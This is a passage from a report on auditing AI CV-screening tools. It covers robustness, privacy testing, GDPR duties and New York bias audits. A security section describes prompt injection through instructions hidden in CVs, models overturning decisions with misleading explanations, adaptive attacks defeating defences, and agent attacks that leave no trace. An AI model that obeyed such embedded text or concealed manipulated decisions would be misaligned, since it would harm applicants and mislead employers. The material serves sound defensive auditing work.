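
In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated each requirement. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.20% were "agree" or "strongly agree". This doesn't mean that 81.20% of the practitioners endorsed the whole list. Agreement was lowest, at 71.88%, for prioritizing stakeholders by their exposure to robustness failures.

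Respondents' comments led to a 44th requirement, which covers outside suppliers, but nobody rated it. An auditor should identify the external models, data and services a system depends on, and state how limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusion. For the CV tool, these dependencies include the supplier's language model.

The survey measured whether practitioners considered the requirements relevant. It didn't test whether audits built on them find more faults, or whether two auditors using them would reach the same conclusion. Owotogbe and colleagues also acknowledge that worthy-sounding statements, such as that an audit should check its data, may attract favourable answers.

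The respondents were fairly inexperienced. About 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and another 41% had one to three years. Only 42 of the 128 said they had carried out this kind of work. The list is useful for spotting gaps in an audit plan, but a firm can't cite it as proof that its audit works.

### When the test itself is wrong

A broken test can produce an excellent result, as Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented in *Auditing the Audit*. To check whether five safety benchmarks measure what they are meant to, they altered the questions and observed how two language models' scores changed. They found five kinds of failure in their own procedure. The last column of the table applies each one to the CV tool.

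| Failure | What happened in the self-audit | How it could affect the CV test |
|---|---|---|
| The change never reaches the model | In two benchmarks, one type of edit left every question the model received unchanged | The script reformats the PDF, but the tool scores a stored copy of the old text |
| Software misreads the answer | It could interpret only 44% of one model's answers on a benchmark and marked the rest wrong | The script reads "41 out of 100" as 100 |
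| The scoring doesn't fit the benchmark | A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype | The script counts rejected applicants as passes |
| The error margin ignores pairs | The calculation treated original and altered questions as unrelated | The vendor compares two averages, so rises and falls cancel out |
| One number has opposite meanings | No response to a changed demographic detail could mean a fair model or a faulty benchmark | A steady score is good after a font change but bad after the licence disappears |

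Li and colleagues introduced one of the faults themselves while repairing another. The new fault produced plausible figures, and they found it only by inspecting the model's raw output.

This small study tested two models, each with seven billion parameters, on five benchmarks with 200 questions per benchmark. It shows that these failures happen but not how often. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could earn the top grade, "confirmatory", because two of the six checks required for it were still only proposals, so the lack of top grades is not evidence about the quality of the benchmarks.

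The first failure is especially dangerous for the CV vendor. If its script never delivers the altered CVs, all 300 will pass and the formula will still give a bound of 1%. An auditor should therefore ask for more than the final figure:

- **Evidence that the change arrived:** the text the model received before and after each alteration, with a count of identical pairs. Identical text is fine if the PDF reader is supposed to remove the difference, but the vendor should say so.
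- **A deliberate fault:** the vendor scrambles the text of 20 strong CVs, and the test has to report flips.
- **Raw results:** the tool's actual output for a sample of passes and failures, alongside what the test software recorded.
- **Every run:** including abandoned ones, with the versions of the tool and the test software.
- **A history of errors in the test:** what went wrong and how the vendor fixed it.

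Li and colleagues propose eight fields for each entry in that history:

1. an identifier and the type of failure;
2. the date and the way someone found it;
3. the results affected;
4. what a reader of the wrong figures would have believed;
5. whether the fault was there from the start or came from a repair;
6. the fix, with a test that catches the old fault;
7. the figures before and after;
8. whether the problem remains.

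The fourth and seventh are essential because without them the auditor can't tell what the wrong figure was or how much it changed. An empty history isn't reassuring, since it may mean that nobody looked.

### Evidence that a system is secure

The CV tool needs the same basic security evidence as any online service: a list of who has access, a record of software updates and a report from specialists who tried to break in. Article 15 also covers weaknesses specific to AI, each of which requires its own evidence.

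| Threat in Article 15 | Example for the CV tool | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds fake "successful" CVs to the training data | Source of each batch; log of who added it |
| Model poisoning | A bought-in model contains hidden behaviour | Supplier checks; file hashes; tests before use |
| Inputs designed to cause mistakes | An applicant hides instructions in a CV | Results of attack tests, with the methods used |
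| Confidentiality attacks | An outsider extracts applicants' details | Attempts to recover known training records |

Hidden instructions are the hardest of these to rule out for tools built on language models. The model receives both its instructions and the applicant's CV as text, so it may treat a sentence in the CV as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. According to *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attack tests, a growing number of researchers think developers can contain the problem but probably never eliminate it.

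Roy and colleagues tested whether models screening CVs would obey instructions embedded in the CVs. Without protection, three of the four models frequently did. Defences included warning the model that the CV was only content to assess, and marking the applicant's text by replacing its spaces with a special character. Such measures could cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but one model kept obeying despite both the warning and the marking, while another resisted every observed attack after a warning alone.

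Roy and colleagues also tested instructions from the system's users. When a user without permission asked the model to waive a mandatory qualification, it complied 65% of the time if the prompt contained no rules about who could do so. Adding such rules reduced this to 6%, and marking the user's text as well reduced it to about 1%. They also checked that an authorised administrator could still grant exceptions, because otherwise a tool that refused everyone would look perfectly secure.

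The model's explanations were a poor guide to whether an attack had happened. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed the decision, the explanation contained a new error or contradiction. For example, one explanation listed a missing qualification as met. A recruiter who reads only the explanation could find it convincing, so an investigator has to compare it with the CV.

Roy and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, but real attackers adapt. *AutoPI* cites research on twelve defences, most of which stopped nearly all attacks in the originally reported tests. Once attackers adjusted their methods, most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a low attack success rate if the testers didn't know about the defence or couldn't change tactics.

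*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models acting as agents, which could use software tools, write code or operate a computer. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts.

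These rates don't predict how often the CV tool would fail. Participants could see the conversation before they attacked and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Developers have also released newer models since. But a low success rate per attempt offers little protection if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Applicants could then share the wording that worked.

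An attack report for the CV tool should therefore state:

- who carried out the attacks, and for how long;
- what they knew about the model and its defences;
- whether they could adapt after a failure;
- how many attempts they made and how many succeeded;
- which version they attacked, and when.

A fixed set of old attacks is useful for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced a known vulnerability, but it can't replace new attacks by skilled people. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition because such test sets go out of date quickly.

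The vendor should also limit the damage a successful injection can do. Roy and colleagues recommend that the surrounding software enforce permissions for important actions, since a model may ignore a rule in its prompt. The vendor could restrict the CV tool's model to returning a score and reasons, so that it cannot invite anyone or change the cut-off. The vendor can also compare the text a person sees on the page with the text the PDF reader extracts, and send the CV to a recruiter if the two differ greatly. An auditor can test both measures by assuming that the model has already followed the attacker's instructions and checking what happens next.

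## Showing that personal data are protected

Documents can show that the vendor of the CV tool obtained its training data lawfully and limited who could see them, but not whether the trained model reveals whose CVs were used to train it. The vendor has to test that by attacking its own model and measuring how often the attack succeeds.

### Which document proves what

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. These roles don't always match those of provider and deployer. When the CV tool scores applicants, the employer is normally the controller and the vendor its processor. But the vendor becomes a controller itself if it trains its next version on 40,000 old CVs, because it is then using the data for its own purpose.

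| Requirement | Document | What an auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Written assessment, dated before training | Why invented CVs would not have been enough; how applicants could object |
| Data minimisation | List of the fields used, with a reason for each | A sample of training files without names, photographs or addresses |
| Provenance | Register of data batches | Source, date and original purpose of each batch |
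| Access control | List of authorised staff; access log | No former staff on the list; a reason for each access |
| Data quality | Data report under Article 10 of the AI Act | Known errors and gaps, such as too few foreign qualifications |
| Risk to people | Data protection impact assessment | A date before first use; updates after changes |

A good check is to pick ten CVs from the training set and trace each back to its batch, its source and the notice the applicant received.

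Job applicants can hardly refuse consent freely, so the vendor will probably rely on legitimate interest as its lawful basis. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has issued an opinion on AI models (EDPB, 2024). The board expects controllers to document that the interest is legitimate, that the processing is necessary for it, and that people's rights and interests don't override it. The vendor's case for necessity is weak if invented CVs would train the model nearly as well. People also have a right to object, and the vendor should let them do so before training, because removing one CV from a finished model may mean retraining it.

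Some CVs mention a disability or a trade union post. The GDPR prohibits processing such "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment involving Meta, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition covers an entire set of data collected in bulk if the set contains even one sensitive item and the items can't be separated at the time of collection. A vendor that copies an employer's whole archive therefore takes a serious legal risk, which it can reduce by having the employer filter the CVs first.

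The supplier of the vendor's language model may have collected personal data from the web. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, recommend measures that leave a record, such as precise collection criteria, lists of excluded websites and filters for certain kinds of data. The vendor can ask the supplier for records of these measures.

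The AI Act adds duties about data quality. *Article 10* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists practices that include documenting where data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Datasets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The need for representative data can conflict with minimisation, since a vendor with few CVs from older applicants may need to collect more. One register can serve both laws if it records each batch's source, purpose, lawful basis and known gaps.

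### The impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a controller's written analysis of personal data processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. It must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to reduce them. Besides the employer's DPIA for scoring applicants, the vendor will probably need its own for training the model.

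The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) announced a DPIA template in April. According to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, consultation on it closed on 9 June and a final version was to follow. Controllers can use another format if it includes the content the GDPR requires.

An assessment is most useful to an auditor if each risk leads to a piece of evidence. One of the vendor's entries might read:

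- Risk: someone works out that a named person's CV was in the training data, which reveals that they were looking for another job.
- Measures: no names in training files; limited access to the model; noise added during training.
- Evidence: membership inference test of 3 March, version 3.2.
- Remaining risk: accepted by the head of product, against the data protection officer's advice to test again with unusual CVs.

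The last line may be uncomfortable to write, but the EDPB wants authorities to check whether the file includes the data protection officer's advice.

EDRi, a European digital rights group, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that letting a deployer, such as a city council, reuse its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in the fundamental-rights impact assessment could narrow the latter to data protection. This is a real risk in hiring, where a DPIA may describe in detail how the council stores CVs but barely mention qualified people whom the tool wrongly rejects.

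### How a model reveals its training data

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts its training examples better. The model mostly learns general patterns, but it can also memorise particular examples, especially unusual or repeated ones. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data, some of which contained personal details.

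A CV tool that returns only a score can't reveal anyone's address directly, but its scores may fit the CVs it was trained on unusually well, which helps an attacker guess who was in the training data.

The vendor might want to call its model anonymous, for example because employers run copies on their own servers. The EDPB accepts this only if the likelihood of obtaining any individual's training data, from the model itself or through queries, is insignificant. It wants to see the threat model, the protective measures, and reports of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the controller has failed its duty of accountability.

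A user can learn something about a person from a model without any leak of that person's data. Suppose the tool has learned that people with forklift licences do well in warehouses, and a user infers that an applicant who was never in the data will do well too. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a consultation draft, suggest comparing the output with a version made without the person's record. If the inference works equally well with both, it comes from the population and not from that person's data.

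### Running a membership inference test

A membership inference test turns that comparison into a measurement. The tester shows the model a record and guesses whether the record was in the training data. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, describe a version for language models that the CV vendor could adapt:

1. Generate 6,000 invented CVs, known as canaries.
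2. Add a random half to the training data and hold back the rest.
3. Train the model.
4. For each canary, measure how much more probable the model finds its text than it did before training.
5. Guess "member" for every canary above a set threshold.
6. Count the correct guesses among the 3,000 members and the wrong ones among the 3,000 non-members.

The test's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it identifies, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. If the model outputs a score and no text, the tester can compare how closely the model's scores fit the known ratings of members and non-members.

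Random selection is essential because if all the members were CVs from 2024 and all the non-members were from 2026, the test might only be detecting dates.

Mitchell and colleagues generate canaries with a language model set to produce less predictable text than usual. These canaries are unusual enough for a model to memorise but still resemble real data. Because the records are fictional, testers can read them and insert them several times without exposing anyone.

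Overall accuracy is a poor measure of privacy risk, because an attack that is right only 52% of the time might still identify a few people with near certainty while guessing about everyone else. Testers therefore report the attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%.

### Differential privacy and the audit bound

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of a computation. For training, let D be a dataset, D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed, and M the training procedure, which involves randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models:

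P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, including the record does not change the probability of any outcome. At ε = 2, it can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. Delta should be well below one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published each of 40,000 CVs with a probability of 1 in 40,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/40,000 but would expose one applicant on average.

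The usual training method limits each example's influence on every update and then adds random noise. More noise lowers ε but usually makes the model less accurate.

A membership test can refute a claimed ε. Let S be all the trained models for which the test would call a particular CV a member. If the CV was in the data, the probability of landing in S is the TPR. If it wasn't, the probability is the FPR. Putting these into the definition gives:

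TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Subtracting δ, dividing by the FPR and taking logarithms gives the audit bound:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the vendor claims ε = 2 with δ = 0.00001, and the test reaches a TPR of 10% at an FPR of 0.1%. Then ε is at least ln(0.09999 / 0.001), or about 4.6. Under the vendor's claim, the TPR at that FPR could not exceed 0.74%, so the claim is false if the measured rates are right. The cause may be a bug, such as code that never adds the noise.

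The auditor also has to ask what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers a single CV and someone applied six times, that person's effective ε can be up to six times the stated value, which means much weaker protection. For a hiring tool, the vendor should define a record as all the data from one applicant.

### Why the bound needs a confidence interval

An FPR of 0.1% means three errors in 3,000 guesses, and another three could easily have occurred by chance. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the example. The last column uses exact binomial limits for both rates, set so that the bound holds with 95% confidence.

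| Canaries in each group | True positives | False positives | ε from the raw rates | ε at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 4.6 | 3.9 |

All three tests refute the vendor's claimed ε of 2. The smallest test would not have refuted a claim of 3, even though its raw rates are identical to those of the other two.

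The calculation assumes that the tester fixed the threshold beforehand and that the canaries' results are independent. Strictly, TPR and FPR are probabilities over many training runs, and early audits trained models repeatedly on neighbouring datasets. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) traces how later researchers got enough evidence from a single run by planting many canaries at once. This takes much less computation, but canaries in one model can influence each other, so an auditor should ask for a statistical method designed for single-run tests.

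The formula gives only a lower bound on ε. If the attack does no better than chance, the bound is zero, which is consistent with any ε. The model may be private, or the tester may have used a weak attack. Even a strong attack on typical CVs may miss the risk to an applicant whose career is unique. The EDPB says of tests in general that passing them is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried.

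An upper limit on ε has to come from a mathematical proof about the training procedure. The proof assumes that the code follows the design, so it makes sense to ask for both the proof and the attack test.

### What audits of real models have found

*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), by Ashwinee Panda and colleagues, showed that audit results depend heavily on the canaries. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, without differential privacy. At an FPR of 1%, an earlier canary design gave a TPR of 4.2%, while their own gave 49.6%. If δ and the margin of error are left out, the formula gives lower bounds on ε of about 1.4 and 3.9. A vendor that used the older canaries could have presented a leaky model as fairly private.

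They also audited a model with a proven ε of 4 and obtained a lower bound of about 1. This result is consistent with the claim, but the true value could be anywhere from about 1 to 4.

Attacks on the much larger datasets used for pretraining are less successful. Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) applied one of the strongest known attacks to models of up to one billion parameters. In realistic settings, the probability that the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member stayed below 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Many verdicts on individual records also varied so much between training runs that they were little better than random guesses. These results offer the CV vendor little reassurance, because fine-tuning on 40,000 CVs is closer to Panda's experiment than to pretraining.

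Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on emails from the energy company Enron. They summarise leakage in one number, μ, which is zero if members and non-members look alike and about 7.17 if their test classifies all 6,000 canaries correctly. The worked example above has a μ of about 1.8. Their canaries produced stronger attacks than earlier designs did.

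They also trained a second model on synthetic text that the fine-tuned model had generated, and then attacked the second model. Membership inference still worked well, and some reconstruction of the canaries was possible. The vendor therefore also has to test synthetic CVs for leakage before giving them to an auditor in place of real ones.

Developers rarely publish privacy parameters for language models. There seems to be no systematic count of how many do, and a model trained without differential privacy usually has no finite ε to publish. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a public register of ε values in 2019. Google did publish values for VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters released in September 2025. It reported ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and found no detectable memorisation in its tests. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), so it is weaker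 for a person who appears in many sequences.

A vendor that publishes ε should also give δ, the unit of protection, the model version and the stage of training covered. If the CV tool's vendor buys a model and fine-tunes it with ε = 4, that figure covers the CVs but not the data the supplier used to train the model earlier.

### Using sensitive data to test for bias

To check whether the CV tool disadvantages disabled applicants, an auditor has to compare selection rates, which requires a record of which applicants are disabled. But health and ethnic origin are special categories of data under the GDPR, so using them requires more than an ordinary lawful basis. An auditor can compare women with men on an ordinary lawful basis because sex, like age, is not a special category.

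The 2026 amendment to the AI Act added Article 4a, which allows this use as an exception. It replaces Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new article also covers deployers and the providers of other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council intended it to apply before the high-risk duties begin, so that providers can prepare. The CV vendor can use it now, but the article doesn't oblige employers to run such tests.

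The processing must be strictly necessary for finding or correcting bias, and all six conditions below must be met. The right-hand column lists suggested evidence for each.

| Condition | Evidence the vendor could keep |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job | Results of an attempt with synthetic CVs |
| Limits on reuse; state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Separate store with codes for names; block on export to training |
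| Strict, documented access controls | Names of the two analysts allowed in; access log |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Network settings; confidentiality terms |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Deletion record |
| Reasons in the records of processing | Entry explaining why the data were strictly necessary |

The ban on access by others complicates audits. If the employer collects data on disability, it can't simply send them to the vendor, and an outside auditor who opens the file may also count as another party. It is safer for the auditor to write the test script and for the employer to run it and pass on only the counts. The auditor can first check the script on invented data.

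The Commission had proposed a standard of necessity for the exception, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the Council and Parliament both raised it to strict necessity during negotiations. The National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the supervisor for EU institutions had asked for this in January 2026. EDRi still counts the revised exception among the changes that weaken or complicate safeguards, and the exception now covers far more organisations than before.

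In June 2026 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission and the EDPB were drafting joint guidelines on the two laws and could adopt them by the end of the year. In *EU AI Act*, Fazlioglu (2026) expects further amendments to both laws, so the vendor should date its legal analysis.

### Personal data in the audit records

The evidence for all these claims also contains personal data. The CV vendor can protect it with the codes, access limits and deletion dates it already uses for its logs, and can leave the key that links codes to names with the employer. An auditor following up a complaint then asks the employer to look up one code.

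Under the EDPB's draft, whether the coded log is personal data for an auditor depends on the auditor's role. If the auditor works on the vendor's behalf, the log is personal data for the auditor whenever it is for the vendor. If the auditor independently decides how and why to use the log, its status depends on whether that auditor could realistically identify anyone from it. An unusual career history can be enough to identify someone, even without a name.

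Totals can also reveal an individual's data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the combined salaries of its six engineers, €550,000, while an internal report gives €480,000 for five of them. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

The CV tool's fairness reports could leak personal data in the same way. Suppose one week's report shows 12 disabled applicants and three interviews, and the next week's shows 13 and four. Someone who knows that only one person applied in between learns that this person is disabled and got an interview. The employer can prevent this by reporting quarterly, without overlapping periods, and withholding figures for groups below a minimum size, such as 20.

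If the vendor chains its log entries with hashes, erasing one applicant's details from the middle of the log would look like tampering. The vendor can avoid this by storing the details separately and including in the chain only a hash of them, calculated with a secret random value. To erase the details, it deletes them and the random value. The chain stays intact, and nobody can use the remaining hash to confirm a guess about who the applicant was.

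## Testing for discrimination and publishing the results

The vendor of the CV tool claims that the impact ratio for women and men is at least 0.9 in every job group with 500 or more applicants. Checking this takes a few divisions, but the answer depends on which applicants the tester counts, which cut-off they use and how they treat people who didn't state their sex. Employers in New York City have had to publish such figures since July 2023. Researchers have studied the results closely, so the city's law offers the best evidence on whether compulsory bias audits work for commercial AI.

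### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. An employer that screens candidates with one has three duties:

- **Audit:** an independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year.
- **Publication:** the employer must post a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool.
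- **Notice:** at least ten business days beforehand, it must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool will assess.

The audit has to cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. It doesn't have to cover age or disability. A vendor can commission one audit for many customers, but each employer remains responsible for having a valid one.

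Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that rejects everyone who scores below 60 on the CV tool is covered. If another employer used the same tool but gave the score the same weight as a phone interview and references, the law would not apply. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that each company decides for itself whether its use of a tool is covered.

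The law also sets no pass mark. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, tells employers in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144. The employer might still breach federal, state or city discrimination laws, which other agencies enforce.

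### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

In an example from the city's rules, 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) go forward. The impact ratio for women is 0.98, which is their rate divided by the rate for men, the group with the highest rate. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

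Most readers will compare the result with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule from US federal guidelines. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Whether a ratio is above or below 0.8 doesn't by itself establish whether there was unlawful discrimination.

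The rule works badly for small groups. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 52% of white men, a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although they must still publish the group's size and selection rate. Leaving it out avoids some meaningless ratios, but the smallest groups then get no assessment.

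Chance matters in larger groups too. Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for warehouse jobs and the tool selects 500 of the men and 360 of the women. The rates are 50% and 45%, so the women's ratio is 0.90. A standard formula gives the margin of error on the logarithm of the ratio:

standard error = √((1 − 0.45)/360 + (1 − 0.50)/500) ≈ 0.050

The 95% range runs from 0.90 × e^(−1.96 × 0.050) to 0.90 × e^(1.96 × 0.050), or about 0.82 to 0.99. The vendor's claim of "at least 0.9" passes on the observed figure but fails if the lower limit must also be at least 0.9. As with the robustness test, the vendor should decide which of the two figures has to meet the threshold before calculating the results.

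### When applicants don't state their sex

Many applicants skip the demographic questions, and the law lets the auditor leave them out of the ratios as long as the summary gives their number. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), calculated how far these people could change a result. If a group has a known number of applicants and selections, and x people are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

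lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + x)

highest rate = (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

Suppose another 200 people of unknown sex applied for the warehouse jobs. The table keeps the men's rate at 50%.

| Assumption about the 200 | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 360 / 800 = 45% | 0.90 |
| All women, none selected | 360 / 1,000 = 36% | 0.72 |
| All women, all selected | 560 / 1,000 = 56% | 1.12 |
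| 89 women, none selected | 360 / 889 = 40.5% | 0.81 |
| 89 women, all selected | 449 / 889 = 50.5% | 1.01 |

(A ratio above 1 means that women do better than men.)

The range from 0.72 to 1.12 rests on the extreme assumption that all 200 people were women, although most known applicants are men, and that the tool either rejected all of them or selected all of them. The last two rows are milder because they divide the 200 between the sexes in the same proportions as the known applicants, but they still assume that the tool treated all the women among them alike. Gerchick and colleagues regard their widest limits as a demonstration, not an estimate.

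They also recommend publishing selection rates for the people who didn't answer, which the law doesn't require. This is easy and rules out the extreme cases, but it may not narrow the range much, and persuading more applicants to answer would help more. Suppose the tool selected 90 of the 200 who didn't answer. If those 90 were all men and the 110 it rejected were all women, the women's selection rate would be 360/910 and the men's 590/1,090, a ratio of 0.73.

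DCWP prohibits inferred data in these audits, so an auditor can't fill in missing answers by guessing applicants' sex from their first names. The ban prevents errors from wrong guesses, but the audit still lacks data on applicants who didn't answer.

### Choosing a fairness metric

The impact ratio does not account for who is qualified. In the next example, half of the men and 40% of the women are qualified for the job, and the tool recognises qualified men and women equally well.

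| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 800 |
| Qualified | 500 | 320 |
| Qualified and selected | 450 | 288 |
| Unqualified but selected | 50 | 48 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 42% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 90% | 90% |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 90% | 86% |

The last three rows correspond to three common definitions of fairness. Statistical parity compares selection rates, and the impact ratio here is 0.84. Equal opportunity compares how often the tool selects qualified people in each group, and these rates are equal. Predictive parity compares how often the tool's selections are correct, and they are correct slightly less often for women.

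No adjustment can equalize the selection rate, the share of selections that are correct, and the share of qualified applicants who are selected, because these groups have different shares of qualified applicants. In each group, the proportion of applicants who are both qualified and selected equals the selection rate multiplied by the share of selections that are correct. It also equals the share of applicants who are qualified multiplied by the share of those whom the tool selects. If two groups match on all three measures, they must therefore have the same share of qualified applicants. The argument over COMPAS, the reoffending score, involved a similar conflict between measures. ProPublica compared groups by the error rates among defendants who did and didn't reoffend, while the maker compared them by how often a given score proved right.

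A big advantage of the impact ratio in hiring is that an employer can calculate it without knowing who is qualified. The other two measures depend on labels for this, and for the CV tool those labels come from recruiters who may themselves undervalue women. An employer should therefore start with the impact ratio and, if it is low, use the share of qualified applicants selected to investigate. An employer that relied only on that share could miss a bias that the tool and the recruiters have in common.

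The impact ratio can also be close to 1 when rejection rates differ widely, if the tool passes most applicants. A tool that passes 98% of men and 96% of women has an impact ratio of 0.98 but rejects women twice as often. For such tools, an auditor should report rejection rates as well.

Firms that carry out these audits have criticised the city's metrics. In 2023, Giulio Filippi and colleagues at Holistic AI, which produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, proposed alternatives that they argued would cope better with unusual score distributions and with cut-offs. The main weakness is that the official ratio is measured at the median score, and the ratio can change with the cut-off, as it did when the warehouse employer raised its cut-off from 60 to 70. A tool can have a perfect official ratio of 1.00 even when half as many women as men reach the score needed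 for an interview.

The calculations the city requires are a minimum, so an auditor can also report the ratio at the cut-off the employer actually uses. For the CV tool, that is the figure that shows what happened to applicants.

### How many employers published anything

The first large study of compliance, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), began within months of the law taking effect. Its 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

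The study can't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a report were breaking the law. An employer without one might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its recruiters' judgement counts for more than the score. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have put the report on an obscure page, or seen the results and kept them private. Notices can go out by email, where an outsider wouldn't see them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

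Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their results. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, with each day of use counting as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and publishing a low ratio gives potential claimants evidence. An employer that doesn't publish may also avoid the fine, because the regulator may never notice.

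According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios in Wright's study were above 0.8. If employers with bad results tend not to publish them, that percentage is weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 audit reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Some reports covered several tools or jobs, so they contained 116 audits in total. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants.

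| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits missing race or sex data for some applicants | 83% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Audits where the team couldn't find when the employer first used the tool | 86% |
| Audits where the team couldn't identify the job | 62% |
| Ratios that could be below 0.8 if all missing applicants belonged to one group | 70% |
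| The same, if missing applicants resembled the known ones | 28% |

The last two rows cover only audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. Even under the milder assumption, more than a quarter of the ratios could fall below the four-fifths threshold. Some audits excluded more applicants for missing demographic data than they included. An employer with that much missing data can't show that its tool treats groups alike, even if its published ratio is good.

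The 53% may be compatible with Wright's 96% because each audit can contain up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations. If each of the 23 had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 60% of audits would contain at least one ratio that low. This is only a rough check because the ratios aren't independent and the samples differ, but it shows that one low ratio among many is weak evidence by itself. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

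A ratio above 1 shouldn't occur, because the law divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, but auditors had interpreted the choice of comparison group in different ways. In some tables, the selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants. The City of New York made a similar error in its own example. One table has 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom 204 go forward, while the table that splits them by sex has 395, of whom 172 go forward. The 13 people missing from the second table would have to account for 32 selections. Adding up the columns is therefore a good first step in checking an audit.

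Some of the data had no connection with real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too little historical data, and DCWP chose not to set requirements for test data. About 16% of the reports used such data. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function in Python. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Random scores tend to look fair whatever the tool does, so an audit that uses them provides no evidence about the tool.

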